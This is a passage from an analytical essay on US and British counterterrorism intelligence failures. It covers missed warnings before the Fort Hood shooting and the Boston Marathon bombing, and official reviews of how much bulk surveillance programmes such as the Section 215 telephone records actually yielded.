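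But hiring more analysts can make it harder to connect evidence if they just divide the work. Suppose *k* analysts divide incoming reports at random and do not talk to one another. The chance that two related reports reach the same person is 1/*k*, and for three reports it is 1/*k*². Going from two analysts to 500 lowers the first chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 500, and the second from 1 in 4 to 1 in 250,000. Real agencies do better because they sort reports by subject and their analysts do talk. But sorting works only if reports about the same plot fall under the same subject. In 2001 the reports about Mohammed went to different units because the CIA treated him as a fugitive.

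Preventing the failures over Mihdhar and Mohammed therefore required a different division of work more than a larger staff. Someone had to remain responsible for each suspect after he crossed a border, with access to both agencies' files and the authority to ask for a search. Someone at headquarters also needed to compare Moussaoui's arrest with the Phoenix memorandum and the summer's threat reports, and to show his photograph to witnesses such as Ressam. A few people could have done this work if they had time away from the daily queue of leads.

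## Fort Hood and the Boston Marathon: warnings lost in databases

On 5 November 2009 Nidal Malik Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas. Between December 2008 and June 2009 he had sent 16 messages to Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American-born cleric in Yemen who encouraged violence against the United States. The FBI had obtained and read all of them. On 15 April 2013 the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev set off two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 200. The FBI had interviewed Tamerlan two years earlier, after a warning from Russia.

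In 2001 the CIA and the FBI held separate parts of the evidence. In these later cases, much of the important evidence was in databases that officials on the FBI's own task forces could have searched. The amount of material contributed to both failures, but the design of the databases, gaps in training and confusion about who was responsible contributed more.

### Two reviewers and 20,000 documents

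After the Fort Hood shootings, the FBI's director asked William Webster, a former head of both the FBI and the CIA, to investigate. The Webster Commission's 2012 report found that an agent and an analyst in the FBI's San Diego office had reviewed the material from the Aulaqi investigation, which the analyst called a "crushing volume". They read about 20,000 documents between March 2008 and June 2009, including 7,143 between Hasan's first message to Aulaqi, on 17 December 2008, and his last, on 16 June 2009. The commission puts their average in that later period at 65 to 70 documents per working day, rising to 132 in the busiest weeks.

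The agent spent about three hours a day reviewing documents, and the analyst spent about 40% of his time on the investigation, or roughly another three hours a day. In one of the TREC tests, reviewers judged about 21.5 documents an hour. At that rate, an average day's documents would take a little over three hours, and 132 documents would take just over six, about all the time the two men had. Their work was probably slower because they had to make several decisions about each document, such as whether it needed translation and whether it was a confidential exchange with a lawyer, and they often both read everything.

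San Diego therefore seems to have been close to its capacity in busy periods. Even so, the two men read all 18 messages, Hasan's 16 and Aulaqi's two replies, which made up about 1 in 400 of the documents they reviewed in those six months. It was harder to recognize Hasan as someone they had already reported.

### The path of the lead

Hasan's first message asked whether Aulaqi would regard Muslim soldiers who had attacked fellow American soldiers as martyrs. The analyst brought it to the agent, who marked it as of interest. The agent then asked military members of San Diego's Joint Terrorism Task Force, in which FBI agents work alongside staff from other agencies, whether the sender was in the armed forces. One of them searched military records and found no match. On 7 January 2009, after further checks, he found an Army officer named Nidal Malik Hasan at Walter Reed Army Medical Center in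 Washington.

The record described Hasan as a "Comm Officer", meaning commissioned officer, but the investigator took it to mean communications officer. The agent therefore feared that Hasan could read intelligence reports and might learn of the investigation, so he decided not to issue a report. The commission thought that senior defence officials could have learned of Hasan's contact with Aulaqi from such a report.

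The San Diego agent sent the FBI's Washington office a lead, a request to look into something, with Hasan's first two messages. He marked it "routine" and left Washington to decide what to do. Sending it as a routine lead affected how long it waited, because routine leads, as in 2001, had no written deadline. In Guardian, the FBI's separate system for tracking terrorist threats, supervisors had to assign each new item within five working days, and staff had to try to resolve it within 30 days. FBI policy did not require San Diego to use Guardian, because the messages did not clearly describe a threat and had come from an existing investigation.

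On about 25 February, nearly fifty days after San Diego sent the lead, a supervisor in Washington assigned it to an officer from the Defense Department's criminal investigative service. The officer read it on 27 May and completed his assessment in four hours. 27 May was the last of the ninety days that FBI staff had, by informal practice, to finish work on a routine lead.

He found that Hasan's electronic personnel file praised his research on Islamic beliefs about military service and that the Army had just promoted him to major. He concluded that the messages were relevant to this research and that Hasan was not involved in terrorism. He could not see the files at Walter Reed, where Hasan's programme directors had ranked him in the bottom quarter.

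The officer and his supervisor decided not to interview Hasan because they feared exposing the Aulaqi investigation and harming Hasan's career. The commission considered the decision flawed because FBI agents routinely invent a pretext for interviews, and an agent could, for example, have asked Hasan about his research.

### The messages that nobody linked

By 27 May Hasan had sent Aulaqi 12 more messages, and Aulaqi had replied twice. Hasan had defended Hamas's rocket attacks on Israel and offered to help Aulaqi financially. On 22 February he wrote that he had joined the US military at 17 and later trained as a psychiatrist. When San Diego sent the lead, it was not certain that the man writing to Aulaqi was the Army officer at Walter Reed. The 22 February message would have almost settled the question, but the analyst marked it as not of interest.

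The two reviewers did not connect any of the later messages with the lead. Their database, DWS-EDMS, could not automatically link a new email to an earlier one from the same sender, so they had to rely on memory, notes or searches. The agent mostly used memory and notes. The analyst kept a spreadsheet but had not added Hasan's name or address to it.

The volume of documents clearly contributed to the missing entry in the spreadsheet. The two men read at least 3,000 documents in the seven weeks before Washington assigned the lead, and it is not surprising that they forgot a name. But the commission says the entry was also missing because the men regarded Hasan as Washington's responsibility and did not think he mattered to the Aulaqi investigation.

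Database searches could also miss messages. A full-text search for Hasan's email address returned only half of his messages, because the search was literal and the address stood directly next to other characters in messages sent through Aulaqi's website. A search by participant returned all of them. The agent happened to use a participant search on 7 January, which is how he found Hasan's second message.

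The required courses for new users of DWS-EDMS did not teach them how to search it. An experienced agent told the commission that the system's slowness discouraged people from searching. The commission attributed the slowness to old servers, heavier use and the growing amount of stored data. By slowing the system, more collection made existing material harder to find, although newer servers would have helped without any reduction in collection.

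The officer in Washington did not search DWS-EDMS and said he had not known it existed. When his supervisor asked whether he had checked all the FBI's databases, he said yes. Their reply to San Diego therefore described Hasan's messages as unanswered, although Aulaqi had answered two of them three months earlier. The supervisor later said, with the benefit of hindsight, that he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen all the messages.

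### Two offices and no owner

The agent in San Diego read Washington's reply around 11 June and thought it inadequate. He did not look for further messages because he believed Washington had already searched. He knew the supervisor in Washington but did not call him. He asked a military investigator on his own task force to contact the officer who had done the assessment, since both men came from the same Defense Department agency.

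The investigator emailed to ask why Washington had done so little. The officer replied that the lead had left it to Washington to decide what action to take, and that he would look again if San Diego had more information or wanted something specific. The investigator remembered calling a few days later and being told that the Washington office did not interview every Muslim who visited extremist websites. The officer did not remember the call, and the FBI has no records of the investigator's calls. San Diego then dropped the matter.

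The office that received a lead was responsible for it by custom, but this was not written policy. Washington expected San Diego to forward any relevant messages, while San Diego expected Washington to search for them. Nobody took the disagreement to a more senior official, who could have settled it.

During this dispute, the database already held a message from 31 May in which Hasan set out a speaker's argument for suicide bombing and said it seemed to make sense to him. The agent had read it and marked it as not of interest because he thought Hasan was reporting someone else's opinion. The right person had read this message in time, so the mistake was one of judgement.

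### What the commission blamed

The commission lists nine factors that prevented the FBI from reliably identifying and managing such messages. Two concern quantity: the volume of material from the Aulaqi investigation and the reviewers' workload. Human error and the ambiguity of language affect any review of documents, and the commission supports these two with the studies of reviewers' accuracy described earlier. The other five are limited training, old and slow computers, poor tools for managing data, difficulty relating the database to the FBI's other stores of information, and no organized quality control. The list covers only the review of documents, so it leaves out the confusion over which office was responsible.

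The report contradicts itself about workload. It says that Washington's assessment of Hasan was "belated, incomplete, and rushed", and names workload first among the main reasons. Four pages later, it says it cannot assess the role of workload, although the delays suggest that the squad had too much to do. Both statements concern the Washington squad and its leads, so neither is evidence about the documents in San Diego. The public version of the report omits the number of leads each squad member handled, so outsiders cannot check the squad's workload.

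The officer opened the lead on the last day that informal practice allowed, so the deadline probably influenced the timing at least as much as his workload did. The commission accepts that the timing could have been a coincidence. A shorter deadline would have made him open Hasan's lead sooner, but it would have delayed other work unless the squad had time to spare.

It is also uncertain how much a better assessment would have achieved. Hasan used his real name and asked for religious opinions on a subject related to his research. Aulaqi was popular with many ordinary Muslims, who wrote to him about matters such as divorce and fasting. The commission accepted that someone with only the first two messages and the personnel file might reasonably have seen Hasan as a researcher. It declined to judge most of the reviewers' individual decisions without seeing them alongside the nearly 20,000 others.

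The commission searched the FBI's databases itself. Apart from the messages to and from Aulaqi, it found only one relevant item that was available before the attack, a 2006 notice that gave Hasan as the contact for anyone interested in serving as an imam at Walter Reed. Its investigators also read the 184 surviving emails that Hasan sent or received in the two weeks before the shootings and found no sign of an imminent attack.

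Nobody could have learned the plan from Hasan's messages to Aulaqi. When Hasan sent the last one, he had not yet moved to Fort Hood, bought the pistol or received notice that the Army would send him to Afghanistan. In June 2009, the FBI could have had at most a reason to investigate him and tell the Army. The commission did not speculate about what would have happened next.

### Five records for one man

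In March 2011 Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) told the FBI's office in Moscow that Tamerlan Tsarnaev and his mother were followers of radical Islam, and that he was preparing to travel to Russia to join underground groups in Dagestan and Chechnya. The Inspectors General (2014) of the intelligence community, the CIA and the departments of Justice and Homeland Security examined how American agencies handled this warning and found that it gave two wrong birth dates for Tsarnaev, 21 October 1987 and 21 October 1988. He was born on 21 October 1986. The FBI's translation also spelled his surname "Tsarnayev".

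An agent on the Boston task force carried out an assessment, the lowest of the FBI's three levels of investigation. He established the correct spelling of Tsarnaev's name and his correct birth date, visited his former college, and interviewed him and his parents, but did not ask about plans to travel to Russia. A customs officer on the task force put an alert with the correct details into TECS, a database that border officers use to check travellers. The FBI found no link to terrorism and closed the assessment in June. It wrote to the FSB twice for more information, but the inspectors found no evidence of a reply.

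In September 2011 the FSB sent essentially the same warning to the CIA, which nominated Tsarnaev for the terrorist watchlist. His watchlist entry produced four more records in TECS. They combined two versions of his surname with the two wrong birth years, so none had his correct date of birth. The four records gave little more protection than one would have, because they all repeated the errors in a single Russian warning.

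An FBI-led unit that tracks terrorist suspects had a chance to correct Tsarnaev's details in December, when one of its analysts noticed that the Boston task force had already assessed him. *The Road to Boston* (2014), a report by the House Homeland Security Committee's majority staff, criticizes the National Counterterrorism Center, which kept the main database behind the watchlist, for not asking the FBI for the correct details, and the FBI for not volunteering them.

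The committee concluded that agencies should have to pass on such corrections. Sharing the birth date would have made the records more accurate. But the Inspectors General point out that if the centre had learned that the FBI had closed its assessment, it might have removed Tsarnaev from the watchlist altogether. Only the customs officer's alert might then have remained.

### The airport, January and July 2012

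Tsarnaev flew from New York to Moscow on 21 January 2012. Customs officers at the airport had him on a list of departing passengers who might be of interest, but they gave him a low priority compared with the others. They did not inspect him or open his record.

The customs officer in Boston had asked in that record for Tsarnaev to receive extra inspection. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, airport officials ranked him low because of how his alert was coded and because the Boston task force had not contacted them about him. The watch officer in the depot case read the message she had ranked low, but the airport officials did not open Tsarnaev's record because of his low ranking, so they did not see the request.

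The public reports do not give a usable count of the passengers flagged that evening, so it is hard to tell how overloaded the officers were. The committee wanted more details before deciding whether there were enough staff. It thought the official guidance on which records to review was a key factor. After the bombing, the customs agency told its officers to review every possible match and improved its software to make this easier. That suggests the work was manageable, though perhaps not with the 2012 software.

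TECS had also alerted the customs officer in Boston three days before the flight. He usually told the FBI agent about such alerts in person or on a sticky note. The Inspectors General thought he had most likely done so this time, although they found no written record and neither man remembered it.

TECS displays an alert to officers at the first passport check for a limited period, after which the officer who created it can change the setting. In March 2012 the accurate record stopped appearing at that check. When Tsarnaev returned to New York on 17 July, the officer scanned his valid residence card, confirmed his identity and admitted him. Under the watchlist alert, officers were supposed to take him for extra inspection even if they were unsure of an exact match. But the alert had the wrong name and birth dates, so the software did not connect it with him.

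Lack of time had some effect in January, when officers were choosing between passengers, but it does not explain what happened in July. The officer in July was dealing with one man and would have had clear instructions if either alert had appeared on the screen.

### Whether the trip would have changed anything

FBI officials disagreed about how important the trip was. The agent who had assessed Tsarnaev said it would not have been significant, because the assessment was closed and the FBI had already asked Russia for more information. His supervisor said he would probably have reopened the assessment and interviewed Tsarnaev. A more senior official in Boston said that news of the trip would have "changed everything", and the head of the FBI's Moscow office called it "huge".

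All of them spoke after the bombing, when it was easy to see the trip as a warning and each had a reputation to protect. But the 2011 warning had predicted such a trip, so recognizing the trip's importance did not require hindsight. The inspectors concluded that the trip justified further investigation. FBI officials told the House Homeland Security Committee that travel alone would not have been enough to reopen the assessment.

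A later episode suggests that better alerts might not have been enough either. In October 2012 an immigration officer handling Tsarnaev's citizenship application asked the agent whether Tsarnaev was a security concern. A TECS search during the background checks had found the accurate record. The agent searched the FBI's case files and replied the next day that there was no concern. Tsarnaev had spent six months in Russia since the assessment, but the agent still relied on its conclusion. Even if the airport had sent the agent a perfect alert in January or July, he might have given the same answer. His supervisor might have answered differently, but did not learn of the trip until after the bombing.

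The agent did not use every relevant search term in 2011 or check several major FBI databases, but more thorough searches would have added little. When the FBI later ran them for the Inspectors General, it found some information about travel by Tsarnaev's mother but little else that was new. The agent also did not interview Tsarnaev's wife or former girlfriend. After the bombing, the former girlfriend described his growing interest in radical Islam, but the inspectors could not tell whether either woman would have told the agent about it in 2011.

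More evidence was available by early 2013. Tsarnaev created a YouTube account a month after he returned from Russia and began posting jihadist videos in about October. The account displayed his name from February 2013, and the inspectors thought the FBI could probably have found it after that by searching public sources. His computers held bomb-making instructions, but the FBI could have examined them only in a full investigation, which would have required a factual basis that the FBI lacked in 2011.

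### Volume and the other causes

One way to separate these causes is to imagine officials with half as much material but the same software, training and rules. The answers in the table are judgements, and the one about Washington's workload is the least certain.

| Missed step | Would half as much material have helped? | Other main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting Hasan to the Defense Department | No | A misread abbreviation |
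| Reading the lead promptly in Washington | Possibly | No written deadline for routine leads |
| Searching for Hasan's later messages | Probably not | Poor training and unclear responsibility |
| Linking those messages to the lead | A little | No automatic link between emails |
| Opening Tsarnaev's record before he left | Probably | A ranking that did not use the request in the record |
| Inspecting Tsarnaev when he returned | No | One record no longer displayed, four with wrong details |

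Halving the number of documents in San Diego would have helped only a little because the agent and the analyst would still have read about 1,500 in the seven weeks after they sent the lead. They would have needed a far smaller collection to keep every correspondent in mind. A collection that small might have left out Hasan, whom the FBI found only because it was collecting Aulaqi's messages.

Software could have linked new messages to earlier leads, however many messages were collected. After an office sent a lead about an email address, the database could have notified that office of each new message from the address. In Hasan's case this would have produced 14 notifications in just over five months. The notifications would not have stopped the agent from dismissing the message about suicide bombing, but he would have known when he read it that the writer was the man in the lead.

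Looser rules for matching travellers' records to a watchlist can catch entries with errors, but they also produce more false alarms. The watchlist had the right day and month for Tsarnaev's birth but the wrong year, and it misspelled his surname by one letter. Suppose the software had ignored the year and treated different English spellings of a Russian name as the same. If 1,000 other travellers a year had a surname close to his, about three of them would have shared his day and month of birth by chance (1,000/365), few enough for officers to check easily. With a common surname and 100,000 such travellers a year, about 270 would have matched a single watchlist entry by chance, and officers would also have needed to compare first names or other details.

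The customs agency improved its matching of Russian names. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, it fully deployed the new software on 9 May 2013, 24 days after the bombing.

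## What official reviews found bulk surveillance to yield

The FBI knew about Nidal Hasan and Tamerlan Tsarnaev before they attacked. Bulk collection, by contrast, is partly meant to find people whom nobody yet suspects. It gathers records on a whole population or channel, and most of the people in those records are not suspects. Several official bodies in the United States and Britain have reviewed such programmes, usually with access to secret files.

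Critics of bulk collection often argue together that it produces little useful intelligence, that narrower methods could produce the same intelligence, and that it makes analysts worse at their work by giving them too much material. Each claim needs its own evidence. A programme that produces almost nothing may do analysts no harm if they can ignore what it stores, and narrower methods may still be able to replace a very productive one. The American reviews strongly support the first two claims about one programme, but there is much less official evidence that bulk collection makes analysts worse at their work.

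### From a telephone number to a lead

From 2006 the NSA collected Americans' telephone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme to the press in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes it in detail. The Board is an independent agency, and its five members saw classified files and watched a demonstration at the NSA.

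About every 90 days, a secret court ordered certain telephone companies to send the NSA their new call records each day. A record typically gave the two telephone numbers and the date, time and length of the call. It did not include the conversation, the customers' names or a mobile phone's location. Most of the calls were between people in the United States. The NSA kept the records for five years, and nobody looked at the vast majority of them.

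To search the records, an analyst needed a starting number, called a seed. One of 22 NSA officials first had to agree that there were specific grounds to suspect the number was linked to a terrorist organization named by the court. The software then found every number that had been in contact with the seed (the first "hop"), the contacts of those numbers (the second), and the contacts of the second-hop numbers (the third).

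If every number has *c* contacts that have not already appeared, the third hop alone contains *c*³ numbers. In the Board's example of 75 contacts per number, the first hop has 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third 421,875. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012, so at that rate its searches would have reached more than 120 million numbers. The real total was probably lower, because suspects linked to the same group would share many contacts.

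Far fewer phone numbers reached investigators. Between May 2006 and May 2009, the NSA sent the FBI and other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 numbers. That is fewer than two reports a week, with about ten numbers in each. The FBI could then use other powers to find out who owned a number, and decide whether to investigate.

The FBI could already demand a suspect's call records from a telephone company, but the Board accepted that the NSA's database had practical advantages. An analyst could search it almost instantly, whereas a request to a company might take days. The database held five years of call records. Regulations required companies to keep theirs for only 18 months, though some kept them longer. The database also combined records from several companies and showed indirect connections.

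In the Board's example of an indirect connection, a suspect, A, calls an unknown number, B. Nothing about the calls looks unusual, so a busy investigator might never ask for B's records. But B also calls C, a number that interests the agency, and the database would show the link between A and C automatically. Here, collecting more helps the analyst because the software joins some of the evidence.

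### Twelve success stories

The Board asked whether the programme had produced results that less intrusive methods could not have matched, and whether any benefit outweighed the harm to privacy. Its chairman told a congressional committee that a programme that did such harm required "a strong showing of efficacy" (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). This standard is harder to meet than showing that the records had ever been useful.

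After Snowden's disclosures, the intelligence agencies listed 54 cases in which the telephone records or a separate programme for intercepting foreigners' communications had contributed to a success. The Board examined the twelve that involved the telephone records and placed each in one or more of seven categories.

| What the telephone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no apparent American contacts | 5 |
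| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped investigators decide which urgent leads to pursue first | 4 |
| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Contributed directly to the disruption of a plot | 0 |

The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The agencies had chosen the cases it reviewed, so these cases are more likely to overstate the programme's value than to understate it.

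Officials often cited a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when it intercepted emails from someone in the United States asking how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi and followed him from Colorado to New York. He gave up the plan after learning he was under surveillance. The telephone records supplied a previously unknown number for his associate Adis Medunjanin, but the FBI already knew of Medunjanin's connection with Zazi. It did not arrest Medunjanin until January 2010, so getting the number quickly had no apparent benefit.

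In two other cases, the numbers from the NSA matched information the FBI had obtained independently: an early plot against the New York Stock Exchange and the investigation of David Headley, who helped plan the 2008 Mumbai attacks. The Board found the same in three cases it did not describe publicly. The remaining five successes on the list were findings that a foreign plot had no apparent American connection. Such findings can save investigators time, but the Board questioned whether they justified collecting the whole country's records.

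The only unknown suspect identified was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego resident. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect connection between his phone and a number in Somalia linked to al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group. The FBI had investigated Moalin before and closed the case for lack of information. It reopened the case and found that he and three others were sending money to al-Shabaab. All four were convicted in 2013, but they had not been planning an attack.

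The Board doubted that the NSA had needed bulk records to find Moalin, because the agency started from one known foreign number and his telephone was also linked to other open FBI investigations. But a request for the Somali number's calls would normally have shown only its direct contacts, so investigators would have had to choose the right contact and request that person's records too. The Board conceded that conventional methods might have been slower or less likely to find him.

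In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled in Moalin's case that the programme had violated the law governing intelligence surveillance. It upheld the convictions because the telephone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. The judges, who had seen the classified file, added that if officials' public statements had given a different impression, that impression was inconsistent with the file. So even the best example may have been weaker than officials suggested.

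### Insurance against a rare attack

Board members Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook opposed ending the programme but supported immediate limits on it, including a reduction from three hops to two. In the Board's example, this would cut the number of phone numbers at the furthest hop from 421,875 to 5,625.

Brand thought her colleagues had given too little weight to future attacks. In her view, the main benefit of the records was that analysts could search them immediately in an emergency, and seven years without one did not prove them useless. Other supporters compared the programme to fire insurance.

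A simple calculation supports this argument. Suppose the programme would prevent attacks at random, at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The chance that it would prevent none in seven years is *e*^(−7*r*). If it prevented one every two years on average, this chance would be about 3%, so the record is strong evidence against a rate that high. But if it prevented one every 20 years, the chance would be about 70%. A programme that stopped one attack on the scale of September 11 every 20 years could be very valuable, but seven years would usually be too short to show it.

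The Board replied that the programme had given no advance notice of the subway plot, the attempted airliner bombing of Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bombing in Times Square in 2010. These cases are more informative than seven quiet years because each was a real plot that the programme might have detected. The airliner case is the weakest evidence because the bomber was living abroad, and records of American calls were unlikely to reveal him. A few missed plots also cannot establish how well the programme would perform against a larger conspiracy with several members in the United States.

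Brand also cited evidence that the programme could have helped prevent the September 11 attacks. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between the hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar and a known al-Qaeda house in Yemen, but did not have the number he was calling from. With a database of American call records, it could have searched for the Yemeni number and found that he was calling from San Diego.

The Board answered that the main failure was in sharing information, and that the NSA could have achieved the same result without the whole country's records. The NSA knew the Yemeni number, and the government could have asked American companies for records of calls to it. The Board's answer is convincing on the law and the technology, although somebody would have had to think of making the request. From 2012 the NSA had permission to run automatic searches on all approved seeds at regular intervals,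 which would have reduced its reliance on one person's judgement.

Cook agreed that the government had not yet shown that the programme, as then designed, justified its risks to privacy. But she thought the Board had concentrated too much on whether the programme had stopped attacks, because investigators could also use the records to confirm other intelligence, set priorities and avoid wasting time on harmless people. She recommended that the agencies develop ways to measure the value of their programmes.

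She also wrote that people looked at the information of fewer than 0.0001% of individuals, which is about 300 people in a country of about 300 million. That is close to the number of seeds used in 2012. Since one search could return hundreds of thousands of numbers, either the figure excludes most search results or analysts looked at very little of what the software found.

### Reviews before and after the Board's report

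The telephone programme began in October 2001 as part of the President's Surveillance Program. Under that wider programme, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect certain international communications and bulk records of calls and internet messages without court orders. The inspectors general of five agencies published an unclassified review of the wider programme in 2009. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the information had been useful in some investigations but had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Most of the leads it produced had no connection to terrorism.

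The inspectors asked officials how they had used the intelligence and what it had contributed, but did not apply the Board's test of comparing the programme with narrower methods. Many officials struggled to name specific successes. This could mean that there were few, or that a single source rarely gets credit when investigators combine several. Strict secrecy also kept some people who might have used the intelligence from knowing about the programme.

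In August 2013 President Barack Obama appointed a Review Group of five outside experts, including Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. The group reported in December that the Section 215 telephone records had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that the government could readily have obtained the information in time with conventional court orders. It recommended that telephone companies or another private body hold the records instead of the government.

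But Morell wrote later that month, in an article cited in Brand's dissent, that the programme "would likely have prevented 9/11" if it had existed then. The two positions are compatible if one counts attacks the programme had helped prevent separately from those it might have prevented. Still, his view shows that finding a low yield did not settle whether to keep the ability to search such records.

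Congress ended the bulk programme with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which barred the government from using its power to demand business records for bulk collection. Telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain records within two hops of a suspected number with a court's approval. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting the records it had received since 2015, because companies had sent some it was not allowed to have.

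The NSA stopped using the new system in early 2019 after weighing its intelligence value against its costs and its problems with compliance and data quality, according to a 2020 review by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Narrowing the collection had therefore not made the program worth continuing. Congress let the amended authority expire in March 2020, and the law reverted to a narrower version from before the Patriot Act.

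### Reviews that found value

David Anderson, a British lawyer and the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws since 2011, reached a much more favourable conclusion in his *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016). Parliament was then considering a bill to put several bulk powers on a clearer legal footing. Anderson and his team examined secret case studies and asked the agencies what they could have done without each power.

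He assessed the four powers separately:

- Bulk interception means collecting communications in transit, mainly those of people outside Britain. Anderson found that it was of vital use to the agencies in several areas, including counterterrorism and cyber-defence.
- Bulk acquisition means obtaining records of communications, but not their content, from telephone and internet companies. He found that these records had helped the agencies identify suspects and respond quickly to threats.
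- Bulk personal datasets contain information such as travel records, mostly about people of no intelligence interest. He found that the agencies used them often and would have struggled to replace them in many cases.
- Bulk equipment interference means hacking into many devices to obtain information. The agencies had not yet used this power, so he called the case for it distinct but unproven.

The two reviews seem to disagree, because bulk acquisition is the power Anderson reviewed that most resembles the American telephone programme. This is partly because the reviewers had different questions to answer. Anderson had to decide whether there was an operational case for each power, and left Parliament to decide whether the benefit justified the intrusion. The Board had to weigh the benefit against the intrusion. British agencies also used their data for more purposes than the NSA, which could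 search the telephone records only for counterterrorism.

Anderson concluded that other methods could sometimes produce the same result as bulk collection, but were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive. His report is therefore evidence against the claim that bulk collection is always replaceable. But the public cannot check much of that evidence, because the agencies supplied most of the case studies and many details are secret. Parliament passed the bill in November 2016.

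President Obama had asked whether software could allow agencies to collect information on particular targets instead of in bulk. In *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that no software could fully replace bulk collection when an agency needed to look into the past of someone it had only just identified. If the agency had not kept the person's earlier communications, a better search program could not recover them.

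This finding is consistent with the Board's. Telephone companies already kept call records for at least 18 months. The NSA's database had an advantage when a suspect's important calls were older than that, or when analysts had to follow contacts across several companies. The Board accepted both advantages in principle but found no case where they had clearly mattered. Data that no company keeps would be harder to replace.

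The Board also reviewed the other programme in the government's list of successes, which operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The NSA uses it to obtain the content of calls, emails and other messages of foreigners abroad. The NSA can collect on a vast scale but must choose each target, so the Board classified the programme as targeted. In 2014 the Board found that the programme had helped the government discover unknown plots and suspects. It reaffirmed the programme's value in 2023, though a majority wanted a court to approve searches for Americans' messages. Officials who cite these findings to defend bulk collection are crediting it with the results of targeted collection. The emails that exposed Zazi also came from monitoring a particular suspect.

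The table compares the reviews of bulk programmes and the narrower system that replaced the American one.

| Review | Low yield? | Replaceable? | Harmful to analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general, President's Surveillance Program (2009) | Largely, at the FBI | No clear finding | Some signs of overload at the CIA |
| President's Review Group (2013) | Yes, not essential to preventing attacks | Yes | No finding |
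| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014) | Yes | Yes, in nearly every case | No finding |
| National Academies (2015) | Not assessed | Not fully, for past communications | No finding |
| Anderson (2016) | No, for three of the four powers | Often not | No finding of harm |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2020) | The NSA judged the value too low for the costs and problems | No clear finding | No finding |

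### Whether bulk collection harms analysis

William Binney, a former technical director at the NSA, is among the best-known people to argue that bulk collection harms analysis. In January 2016 he told a British parliamentary committee that bulk collection had led to deaths by overwhelming analysts with data. He recommended selecting communications connected to suspects and discarding the rest as early as possible.

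Binney had decades of experience, but he retired in October 2001 and could not observe the later telephone programme from inside. He had also helped develop a rival system that the NSA rejected. His argument is plausible if analysts have to read much of what an agency collects, as in the worked example of rare targets.

Analysts searched the Section 215 records when they had a suspicious number, rather than reading through them. Bulk interception, as Anderson describes it, is similar in that the agencies filter the communications and select some for examination, so analysts see only a small part of what the system collects. The size of an archive therefore does not determine how much an analyst must read, although a large one can still cost money or slow down searches.

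Leads produced by software can cause more trouble. In January 2006 *The New York Times* reported, citing current and former officials, that the NSA had sent the FBI thousands of tips a month after the September 11 attacks. Hundreds of agents had to check them, and virtually all led nowhere or to innocent people. The report is fairly direct evidence that a surveillance programme took investigators' time from other work, although it does not show that they missed an attack as a result. By contrast, from 2006 to 2009 the Section 215 programme produced only about 19 phone numbers a week for all the agencies that received its reports.

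The inspectors general found that some CIA analysts with access to intelligence from the President's Surveillance Program had too many other priorities and sources to make full use of it. The analysts also found much of it vague or lacking in context. The programme therefore added to the material that analysts did not fully use, but this does not show that their other work suffered.

British documents describe a more general shortage of people to examine the data the agencies had collected. In a draft report of February 2010, leaked by Snowden and published by The Intercept, officials wrote that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully". They warned that the agency might fail to find life-saving intelligence in data it already held. Officials attributed this to a lack of staff and tools in a second report, from March. Except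 in the most urgent cases, investigators received unfiltered internet data and often did not assess all of it.

The officials wrote the February report to brief the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, which may have given them a reason to emphasize what MI5 lacked. But they were also admitting a serious weakness, and figures in a 2009 study are consistent with their warning. A British programme called PRESTON had intercepted more than 5 million communications in six months, and 97% were "not viewed". Staff therefore looked at roughly 800 or 900 a day at most.

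Staff may have chosen the most useful 3%, but the study still raised concerns because every PRESTON target was a person or organization named in a warrant signed by a minister. The figure shows that an agency can fall behind even when it collects only from targets it has a reason to watch. It is not evidence that bulk collection harmed analysis, because PRESTON was not bulk collection.

The Intercept asked whether such problems had contributed to the murder of Lee Rigby, a British soldier, in London in 2013. MI5 knew both killers, and one had written in an online message about murdering a soldier. But Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found in 2014 that the agencies did not have this message until after the attack, so reading more of the material they already held would not have revealed it.

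The Home Office declined to comment on the documents. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency that ran the unit behind PRESTON, replied that its work was lawful, necessary and subject to rigorous oversight. It did not address the warning about unread material.

The documents that kept the FBI's two reviewers in San Diego so busy also came from a targeted investigation. Replacing bulk collection with warrants for particular suspects would protect many people's privacy, but it would not have reduced the number of documents those reviewers had to read.

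## Drone video and the origins of Project Maven

Staffing became a serious problem once the US military began flying drones over Iraq and Afghanistan around the clock, because analysts can skim a document but need an hour to watch an hour of live video. The drones' cameras produce full-motion video, which is continuous footage that analysts can watch live or afterwards. In 2010 Lieutenant General David Deptula, the Air Force's intelligence chief, predicted that the service would soon be "swimming in sensors and drowning in data", a remark quoted in Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (2012).

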